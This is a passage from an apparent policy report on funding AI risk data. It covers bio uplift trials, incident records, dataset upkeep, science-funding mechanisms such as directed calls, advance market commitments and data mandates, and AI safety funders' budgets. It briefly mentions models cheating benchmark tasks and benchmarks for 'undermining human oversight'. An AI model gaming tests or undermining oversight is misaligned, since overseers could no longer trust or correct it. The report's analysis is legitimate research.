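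*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on a screen and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. These results are very different from those of the laboratory study, but the two studies don't contradict each other, because accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory are different outcomes. A funder who wants to know about laboratory work therefore can't rely on the cheaper on-screen test.

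The biology laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year, one of its researchers writes in a post for METR (2026). The researcher compares this with about $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another, and argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people to run them, especially operations staff. That is plausible, but money is still a constraint for many funders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 teams. The average grant, roughly $450,000, would have paid for about a quarter of the trial. At least two of the funded projects compare people working with and without AI, both on cybersecurity.

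The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design, but the Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A funder who wants to avoid suspicion of bias could leave the decision to publish to people with no stake in the results.

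The results changed some forecasters' estimates of risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results before they were known. The median predictions were success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The researchers also asked for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of that chance fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range of estimates narrowed. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The more reliable finding was probably that novices rarely succeeded, with or without AI, since the effect of AI remained uncertain.

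The main weakness of such studies is that they are slow. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the companies had already replaced the models it tested. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and METR soon afterwards estimated its time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, compared with about two hours for o3, one of the best models available when the trial began. These estimates don't measure ability in biology.

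METR's post proposes repeating such trials every six months, which would cost about $3.8 million a year at the same price. The post says adding another model should be simple once a trial has recruited its participants. This is true if participants may use whichever model they like. But comparing two models would require separate groups, each large enough to give a clear result.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, is the closest substitute. It reanalyzes the 2025 records, focusing on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and then join them. According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces but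 only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a lack of practical skill.

According to the participants' notebooks, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Much of the failure came from choices that a better model could have corrected, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes.

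This gives some reason to expect a new trial to show more uplift than the forecasters predicted. Their median prediction for a 2026 repeat, made before the reanalysis, was a 7% success rate with AI. But the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

### Records of incidents and use

Experiments show what AI could help people do, but researchers need records from ordinary life to find out how often harm happens. The public records all come from sources that leave a lot out.

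The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts reports from anyone. Most reports link to news stories, and editors decide which reports describe a new incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the news and sort the articles. Collections of donated conversations record ordinary use as well as harm. WildChat, for example, gave people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers keep and publish their conversations.

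| Collection | Source | What it tends to miss | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news stories | Harms that nobody reports or that get little press | Editors to check reports and merge duplicates |
| OECD monitor | Automated search of news | The same, plus articles that the software misreads | Checks on the software as language and news sources change |
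| Donated conversations | Users who agree to share | People who avoid being recorded, and harm that happens after the chat | New recruitment, removal of personal details, new models |

A count of news reports can rise while the number of incidents stays the same. If 1,000 AI-assisted frauds happen each year and journalists cover 2% of them one year and 4% the next, a database built from news reports will list 20 frauds the first year and 40 the second. Companies also disclose some incidents months late, which distorts the trend further.

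Two independent lists can reveal roughly how much both of them miss. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are on both, the estimated total is 1,000, so the two lists together would contain fewer than half of all incidents. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The two incident collections in the table don't meet that condition because both depend on the news. A famous case will be in both, so the formula would give too low a total.

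A grant could pay for data from sources other than news reports, such as police records or a survey of victims. If 1% of people in a random survey of 10,000 said they had lost money to an AI-assisted scam in the past year, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. Repeating the survey every year would show a trend that doesn't depend on what journalists cover. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

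Donated conversations have a known number of users and messages, so researchers can calculate how common a behaviour is among the donors. Those rates may not apply to other users. For example, the WildChat figures that Yu and colleagues used for sexual and self-harm requests come from people who accepted free access to a service that records their conversations. A funder could instead pay a random sample of the public to download and share their chat histories. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, because some people would refuse and others would delete conversations before sharing.

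Small samples also miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 has a dangerous conversation in a given month, a panel of 2,000 donors would include two such people on average, and none about 13% of the time. Grants can therefore produce good data on common problems such as bad advice, but only AI companies have large enough records to study rare ones.

### Keeping a dataset useful

Funders usually pay for a dataset once, although much of its value depends on work in later years. For example, in January 2026, less than a year after first publishing results from its original 170 tasks, METR removed 15 of them and changed 53, together 40% of the suite. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. For 26 of the changed tasks, METR also re-estimated how long a human would take.

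At the same rates, the 20-task suite in the budget above would need changes to eight tasks a year and new human times for three. If each change takes 30 hours and new times cost as much as the original ones, upkeep would cost about $79,000 a year, or a sixth of the original budget. Adding longer tasks would cost extra. A funder could commit this money at the start and release it each year if evaluators still use the suite.

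Changing a dataset can break the series of measurements that makes it valuable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. If no models had been tested on both suites, a reader could have mistaken these shifts for a change in the models. A grant for a new version should therefore cover running the old and new versions on the same models before companies withdraw the older ones.

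Keeping test tasks private protects them from ending up in training data, by accident or on purpose. When METR tests an open-source model, it has to find a hosting company that will not retain its private tasks. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors in the tasks. One compromise is to publish a sample, let an independent reviewer inspect the rest, and keep a few in reserve that nobody uses in ordinary testing. If a model does much better on the regular tasks than on equally hard reserve tasks, the regular ones were probably in its training data.

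Good documentation lets other people find mistakes and ask new questions. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial and published their analysis code. They also disclosed that they had lowered, fivefold, the standard for producing a virus after the sessions ended but before they knew which participants had used AI. That disclosure lets readers judge the change. The notebooks and conversation logs turned out to be just as important, because Rodriguez and colleagues later found wrong choices that the original spreadsheet entry for "correct materials" did not show. For tests of AI systems, the equivalent is to save every run in full, with the exact model version, instructions, tools and spending limit.

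Some of these records are too dangerous or too personal to publish. The 2025 trial kept the practical risk low by using unrelated, harmless materials for each stage, and specialists in virology and national security reviewed the paper before its release. Detailed logs of a model helping someone with a hazardous procedure need more care. A grant can require grantees to publish the scores and code but share the logs only with researchers who pass a check and agree to conditions on their use. The grant should also pay someone to run those checks for as long as the data are useful.

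## How other research fields direct work to neglected subjects

Compute grants and data-collection grants pay for effort, before anyone knows whether the work will produce anything useful. Funders and governments can instead pay for results, by promising money to whoever delivers a specified product, or require a company to supply data before it can sell something. A cheaper approach is to publish a list of what is missing and hope that funders act on it. Medicine and chemical regulation have used all of these approaches for long enough to show how well they work.

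### Why research keeps returning to the same genes

Neglect is easier to measure in human genetics than in most fields, because a draft of the human genome published in 2001 gave scientists a nearly complete list of possible subjects. People have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) that scientists had published on 16% of these genes by 1991, and that this group still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. On average, a gene in this group got about five times as much attention as one first described later.

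To find out why, they gathered 430 measurable properties of 12,948 genes and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had attracted. For genes outside the training data, the predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model with only 15 of the properties reached 0.61. Those 15 include the gene's length, how many tissues use it and how strongly its protein repels water. Scientists had long suspected that such properties affect how easily older laboratory methods can handle a gene. Adding the number of papers on matching genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

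Medical importance explains less of the pattern. A similar model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases alone. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention.

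Some of this neglect may be reasonable. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that little-studied genes tend to be less active, younger in evolutionary terms and confined to fewer tissues. That makes them harder to study in laboratory animals, but they can still be important. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) suppressed 260 little-known genes that fruit flies share with humans, and the flies' survival suffered in 62 cases (24%). The team had picked genes that occur in most animals, so a typical neglected gene may matter less.

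Funders can't direct research to neglected subjects simply by asking for original work. Stoeger and colleagues examined NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative research, including some that require no preliminary results. Half of the publications from these grants concerned the same 5% of genes that dominate the rest of the literature. Applicants can use original methods or ideas to study a familiar gene, so a call for proposals has to name the neglected subjects.

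Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which neglected genes drop out of research. Experiments can now test nearly every gene at once, so the choice of what to test no longer explains much. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. No abstract could list thousands of genes, but the genes they named were much better known than the rest. Later papers that cited the 148 studies named 692 of the genes, which were about as well known as the 161.

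Researchers have little reason to fear that work on less-studied genes will be ignored. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers focused on these genes have typically attracted more citations than papers on popular ones. For large-scale experiments, they found no significant difference, so researchers have few citations to gain or lose. Practical convenience probably has more influence on which genes they name. They were more likely to name a gene if other papers already existed on it or if a laboratory supplier stocked a ready-made copy of its DNA.

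If a grant pays only for a broad experiment, the results on neglected subjects may stay in a data file, unstudied. The grant could also set aside money to follow up a few of them. In AI safety, a grant for testing a model in forty languages could require the team to publish the averages and also investigate the worst results in languages with little existing research.

### What a programme for neglected genes changed

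The NIH launched Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG) in 2014 to promote research on poorly understood proteins that drugs might be able to target. It concentrates on three protein families: kinases, ion channels and G-protein-coupled receptors. *Target 2035*, an update on a wider effort to make chemical tools for every human protein, reports that IDG develops such tools for neglected members of these families, along with laboratory tests, maps of how the proteins interact, and mice that lack the relevant gene. IDG also runs public databases. One of them, Pharos, combines many sources and ranks proteins by how much data exists on them, according to *TCRD and Pharos 2021*.

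Several scientists who worked on IDG objected that Stoeger and colleagues had overlooked efforts like theirs. Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Far away from the lamppost* that an international consortium that breeds mice without particular genes had already investigated 47% of the 500 genes on Stoeger and colleagues' list of promising but neglected ones. Many researchers apparently did not know about some programmes that had supplied materials for more than a decade. Oprea and colleagues also wrote that funders usually want evidence that a project will work, but nobody can gather that evidence on a neglected gene without funding, a problem IDG was meant to solve.

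In *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues welcomed the programmes but doubted that they were large enough. About 18,000 genes were neither on their own list nor eligible for IDG money. A recent IDG call would fund up to seven projects, each with at most $100,000 for at most a year, which is less money and much less time than a standard NIH research grant. They questioned whether a team could build the necessary tools from scratch on those terms, and warned that unusual choices can harm a junior researcher's career.

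Both sides are partly right, because they counted different things. Oprea and colleagues counted data and materials, while Stoeger and colleagues mostly counted papers. A mouse strain that any laboratory can order is usable evidence even if nobody has written about it, so counting papers overstated the neglect. But the 47% applies to 500 genes that Stoeger and colleagues had selected for being easy to study, so we can infer little from it about the other 18,000.

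Existing data can also narrow a gap cheaply. *The reactome pathway knowledgebase 2022* reports that of 7,031 human proteins classed as understudied, 1,940 were already in its map of chemical reactions in the body and another 890 were one step away. The Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG) program helped build a website that shows researchers these connections, which can suggest what an unfamiliar protein might do.

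Attention has shifted somewhat since IDG began. Rocha and colleagues scored groups of related proteins by how much scientists know about them. The share of human protein groups with low scores fell from 43% to 23% in ten years. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, describe NIH policy as a partial success. They cite a study that found that the NIH gave unusually strong support to research on new genes compared with other funders.

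Whether IDG caused the change is less clear. Rocha and colleagues found that the genes that went from unknown to fairly well known were mainly connected with cilia, the tiny hairs on cells, rather than members of IDG's three families. Knowledge of well-known genes also continued to grow faster than knowledge of obscure ones, and Eswaran and colleagues still found a very uneven distribution in 2026. A fair test would compare genes on IDG's list with similar genes left off it, before and after 2014. Future programmes could make such a comparison easy by choosing at random which of several equally promising subjects to support first.

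### The price of changing direction

The NIH also issues directed calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Congress also influences the choice of topics by asking the agency to support research on particular diseases.

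Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, reports that the calls temporarily change what scientists study. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

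Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to apply for funding on a less familiar subject. For each funding call, he measured how closely its subject resembled a scientist's earlier work, how much money was available, and who applied. If scientists apply to calls further from their earlier work only when more money is available, the extra amount indicates how much they need to change direction. Myers estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for a 30% change in direction, and changes of that size are common in his data.

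Smaller moves are also expensive. An early version of the study, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, put the cost of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. This change is one standard deviation on Myers's measure of similarity. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between running a similar trial of a dengue vaccine next and working on a new kind of vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

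Whether scientists apply for funding depends much more on how closely a call matches their work than on how much money it offers. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work best matches a call has about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Doubling the budget of a badly matched call may therefore attract few additional applicants.

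Directed calls can still be worthwhile despite these estimates, because the extra money pays for research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. The estimates come from biomedicine, where a single piece of equipment can cost over $100,000. Researchers who evaluate AI systems mostly need software and access to models, so switching subjects should cost less, though they would still have to learn the new subject.

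That cost is visible in the quality of later work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured how far scientists moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's previous three years of work:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and b lists the same for the earlier work. The pivot is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if no journal appears in both. If the earlier work cited journals A and B equally and the new paper cites A and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

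Across 26 million papers, Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of those closest to the author's past work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Part of the difference could arise because weaker researchers change subject more. But when they compared papers by the same person, the closest were still 2.1 percentage points more likely than that person's other work to be highly cited, and the furthest were 1.8 points less likely. The penalty for moving to a distant subject also appeared among the many researchers who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, when the subject was urgent and money was available.

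Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and scientists in a fast-changing field may benefit from changing topics. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined scientists during the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. After 2013, those who moved further from their earlier work published less, but their papers had more impact. AI safety is probably closer to this case than to medicine, although deep learning was a method that everyone was adopting, which is very different from a neglected risk.

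Help from someone already in the field may reduce the penalty for changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD outside their original discipline are less likely to be admitted. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who enrolled in a new field were also less likely to graduate, so prejudice doesn't fully explain the lower admission rate.

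A funder of AI risk data could therefore look first for people whose skills already fit. Researchers who build language software for Yoruba or Bengali would have less to learn before testing AI safety in those languages than safety researchers who speak neither. If no such group exists, the funder could pay for several months of learning and an experienced partner. Myers knew of no grant whose stated purpose was to help a laboratory change its focus.

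The fading effect matters less for some AI data than for medicine, because a team that studies a neglected risk for two years can still produce a useful dataset before it moves on. The effect matters much more for a yearly series of measurements, which loses most of its value if the team leaves.

### Publishing a list of gaps

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Organisers collect questions in a survey and remove those that existing research has already answered. Participants then narrow the list at a workshop, usually to ten.

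The resulting lists differ from what researchers study. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared priorities from these partnerships with registered clinical trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products accounted for 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians were more interested in therapies such as exercise, psychological treatment and education, which few companies can sell at a profit.

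The evidence that the lists redirect money is weaker. Britain's public funder of health research coordinates the Alliance and considers the Alliance's priorities when choosing subjects, so at least one funder is likely to use a list. But most follow-up studies rely on interviews and examples of funded projects, so they can't show how many of those projects would have been funded without the lists.

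G-FINDER, an annual survey with data from 2007 onwards, records how much governments, charities and companies spend on developing medicines and other products for neglected diseases. The first survey found about $2.5 billion in spending, nearly 80% of it on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. By 2018 the total was about $4 billion, and those three diseases received about 70%. Some of the increase reflects inflation and more organisations answering the survey.

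The change is in the direction the survey's creators would have wanted, but it is small for eleven years of publicity, and many other campaigns under way at the time could also have contributed. Funding responded much faster to an emergency, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which caused spending on Ebola research to more than triple between 2014 and 2015. G-FINDER may help most with accountability, because without a record nobody could tell whether a government had spent the extra money it promised.

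The Alliance's method is also limited because it relies on participants who know their illness and can say what they need. Nobody has yet experienced the most severe harms that future AI systems might cause, so the method would better suit present harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice from chatbots.

### Paying for results

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product at a set price if a company makes one that meets a set standard. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to such a scheme for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The scheme started in 2009. Companies had little reason to build factories for the poorest countries because those countries could not pay much and buyers could press for a lower price once a factory existed.

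The fund paid companies extra on their early sales. A company that agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, 15% of the annual target of 200 million, could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received an extra $3.50 per dose until that money ran out, after about 64 million doses. It then had to supply the remaining 236 million for no more than $3.50 each.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who had worked on the idea, reported in 2020 that the scheme had supported three vaccines. More than 150 million children had received one of them, and the economists estimated that this saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than it did for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment.

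Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives about $2,100 per life, but that figure is too low because it leaves out the ordinary price of the vaccines and counts every life they saved, including those of children who would have received them without the scheme. The rotavirus comparison is better evidence, though it involves only one other vaccine.

Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the fund overpaid two large companies, GSK and Pfizer, for vaccines they would have produced anyway. The criticism is fair about the vaccines' invention, because both were close to approval or on sale when the scheme began. It is weaker about manufacturing, since the donors mainly needed more factories. Competition came only in 2020, when the Serum Institute of India began supplying a third vaccine at $2 a dose.

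In 2007, the US Congress created the priority review voucher, which rewards companies without spending public money directly. A company that wins approval for a treatment for a listed tropical disease gets a voucher to have another drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten. It can also sell the voucher. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for defences against threats such as bioterrorism. Companies have paid between about $67 million and $350 million per voucher.

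It is doubtful that vouchers lead to many new treatments. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said the vouchers had influenced their decisions, but they had an interest in keeping the programme.

Loose rules made the problem worse. A company could earn a voucher by getting an existing drug approved in the United States, and it did not have to make the drug affordable. Novartis received a voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug that many countries had used for years. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned one for miltefosine, an existing treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, and sold the voucher for $125 million. Congress tightened the rules in 2017 by requiring new clinical research for the tropical disease voucher.

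The value of a voucher also doesn't depend on the value of the treatment, so a company that develops a minor improvement receives the same prize as one that develops a cure. The vaccine fund avoided this problem because companies earned money only when countries ordered doses.

### Requiring companies to produce data

Since 2007 the European Union has applied a rule known as "no data, no market" to chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide information about its hazards. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that sell the same substance must share results from animal tests, so they don't repeat the tests.

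The rule produced far more data than any grant programme could have bought. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. But German authorities examined registrations for the chemicals sold in the largest quantities and found serious gaps in at least a third. Some companies had left out tests or replaced them with weak arguments that a similar chemical was safe.

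Companies risked little by submitting poor data. Under the "no data, no market" rule, a company had in practice often needed only a full set of documents, whatever their quality. The agency initially checked mainly that a registration was complete, and the law required it to examine only 5% of registrations in detail. A company could usually keep selling its product while the agency asked for missing information. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of registrations examined in detail to 20%.

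The United States has used both a reward and a legal requirement to get companies to study their drugs in children. Doctors had long given children medicines that had been tested only in adults. Since 1997, a company that completes studies requested by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received six more months without generic competition. It receives the extra months even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children, so the reward gives it no reason to hide a disappointing result.

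The reward can far exceed the cost. Jennifer Li and colleagues examined nine drugs in 2007 and found a median net gain to the company of $134 million, ranging from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $508 million. The reward depends on the drug's sales, which are mostly to adults. A company with a popular drug for high blood pressure therefore has much more reason to run a study than one with an old, cheap drug that children need.

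The duty dates from 2003 and requires studies in children for many new drugs. The FDA can let a company finish them after the drug goes on sale for adults, and often has. Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 222 such studies, typically for almost seven years after the drug's approval, and reported in 2018 that companies had completed only 75 (34%). The share of drugs with information for children on the label had risen from 16% to 41%. Together the reward and the duty have improved the information on hundreds of labels, but a company has little reason to finish its studies quickly once it has permission to sell the drug.

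### Conditions for using these methods on AI risk data

| Approach | What it needs | AI risk data that could fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed call | People with suitable skills, and funding that lasts | Safety tests in neglected languages | Few teams can run laboratory uplift studies |
| Published list of gaps | Agreement on the list, and a funder who uses it | Questions about fraud, bad advice and other present harms | Nobody has experience of future harms |
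| Payment for results | A product that a buyer can define and check | Human working times on specified tasks | The buyer can rarely define a good new evaluation in advance |
| Duty to produce data | A regulator that controls sales and can check quality | Standard tests before release | The tests go out of date quickly |

Directed calls for proposals are the easiest of these methods to copy, because a single foundation can issue one. They suit risks for which a workable method exists and people with the necessary skills already work in related fields. A shared list of neglected risks would improve the calls, and funders could produce one cheaply by publishing what they spend on each risk, as G-FINDER does for diseases. The coverage studies of AI safety count benchmarks and papers, so they can't show how much funding each risk receives.

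Payment for results requires a more exact description of the product, and human baselines come closest to having one. A funder could promise a fixed sum for every task of 16 hours or more that independent reviewers accept and three experts complete. In the baseline budget for METR's kind of test, 20 such tasks cost $468,000, or $23,400 each. If reviewers accept 60% of submitted tasks, a team needs $39,000 per accepted task to break even. Small nonprofits may be unable to absorb the loss on rejected work, so the funder could pay part of the cost upfront.

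The same promise would work badly for a test of whether models deceive their users. Researchers still disagree about what such a test should measure, and a team could satisfy a written specification with an uninformative benchmark, much as companies earned vouchers for old drugs. The payment also should not depend on what the data show, because a prize for demonstrating a dangerous ability would encourage teams to exaggerate it. The American reward for studies in children is a better example to follow because it is given for a completed study whatever the result.

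AI risk data also lack an obvious buyer. Vaccine makers knew that health services wanted their product and would use it for years. An evaluator can't count on comparable demand from governments, and a benchmark may be obsolete within fourteen months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 was. A commitment to buy data would have to be short or cover each new round of measurements.

Of these approaches, only a legal duty to test puts the cost on the companies whose products create the risk, and it can cover tests that only those companies can run. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. The chemicals rule suggests that the regulator will need enough staff to examine a large share of the results and the power to stop sales when the data are poor. In the United States, most of the studies of children's medicines that companies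 could finish later were still unfinished years afterwards, which suggests that regulators should demand the data before release. That is harder for AI, because no regulator yet has a trusted test for every important risk. Grants could pay to develop the missing tests, and the law could then require companies to run them.

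## How funders of AI safety choose what to support

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so its staff have a large influence on which missing tests and datasets are funded. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Other funders choose projects quite differently, and some of their methods give neglected risks a better chance of being funded.

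### The size of the budgets

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A higher estimate for 2025, about $400 million, is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, one of which is for catastrophic risks in general.

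| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own count of commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Its own figure for 2025; for 2026, double the $177 million it added in the first half |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | About $250 million | A guess, based on plans to spend $1 billion on all causes |
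| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | Its own figures, which include some other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | One safety programme in 2025; a guess for 2026 |

Adding these figures together would be misleading. Coefficient Giving and Longview both advise other donors, so the same grant can appear twice. Many commitments also cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The rest is too little to cover more than $1 billion of AI grants as well as biosecurity and animal welfare, so some of the AI money may be paid later or come from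 other donors.

The amount spent on evaluations is harder to find out. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) estimates that evaluations received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Coefficient Giving had recorded by autumn 2024, or about $19 million. One person made this estimate in a few hours by sorting the organisation's public grants, mostly by their names. Most of the $19 million came from a single call for benchmarks. The same $19 million is only 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for the whole of 2024, though the true share could be higher if later or unpublished grants also paid for evaluations.

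The amounts have grown since then. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is more than the analysis counted for all evaluations in 2024, although Epoch AI will also use the money for research on the economics of AI.

### Directed calls for benchmarks

In November 2023, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. The resulting grants helped pay for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, such as designing laboratory procedures and interpreting figures. Both became part of British and American government tests of new models before release. Few grants for AI risk data have such a clear record of use, though that record doesn't show that the results changed any decision about releasing a model.

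Both benchmarks also had limits that Coefficient Giving acknowledged when it issued a new call in 2025. Cybench measures skills that a serious attacker would need, but not the ability to find the most valuable unknown software flaws. On LAB-Bench, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories.

The 2025 call identified three gaps:

- Benchmarks for dangerous abilities were too easy and covered only some of the risks.
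- Researchers could not reliably predict how a model's abilities would change with its size, or with better tools and further training.
- Outside evaluators had too little access to models, and tighter security at AI companies would probably reduce it further.

Among other conditions, Coefficient Giving required each new benchmark to measure an ability that a plausible route to global catastrophe depends on. The abilities it was most interested in were doing AI research, quickly mastering unfamiliar competitive environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish. Applicants could propose other abilities if they explained how a catastrophe would require them.

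The benchmarks also had to test agents, and high scores had to correspond to high performance in the real world (construct validity). For example, a test of general programming has weak construct validity as a measure of hacking. The hardest tasks would probably need to take leading experts days or more. Coefficient Giving wanted designers to keep some tasks private and compare scores on the private and public ones, to detect models that had been trained on the answers. It preferred, but did not require, partial credit for unfinished tasks and comparisons with both professionals and novices.

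Applicants to Coefficient Giving began with a form meant to take no more than an hour. If the funder was interested, they spent two to six hours on a full proposal. Coefficient Giving aimed to respond within three weeks at each stage. A grant investigator then worked with successful applicants on the plan and budget.

Human comparisons are expensive on tasks this long, and the condition on catastrophe rules out some cheap and useful studies. Gaikwad's test of harmful requests in five languages did not involve agents and would almost certainly have failed that condition. The condition is reasonable for a funder concerned with catastrophes, but someone else then has to pay for data on fraud, bad advice or unsafe answers in neglected languages.

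A call for proposals can also steer applicants without excluding anyone. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025), the guide to a separate call on technical safety, lists 21 subjects. Open Philanthropy marks its favourites with a star and uses a dagger for those where a proposal has to be unusually good.

### Active grantmaking

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) distinguishes passive grantmaking, in which the funder assesses the proposals that arrive, from active grantmaking, in which the funder decides what should exist and finds someone to create it. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, writes that even passive grantmakers can change a project, for example by expanding one part of the budget or making the second half of a grant depend on progress.

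Coefficient Giving has moved towards the active method. On 25 January 2026 it closed its open call for work on AI governance. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff would spend more of their time identifying and addressing critical gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, describes the new work as finding a gap, recruiting a strong founder for a project that would fill it, and helping the founder start quickly. His examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices and more specialised auditors.

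Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, applies this method on a larger scale. It invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, direct approaches and pitch days.

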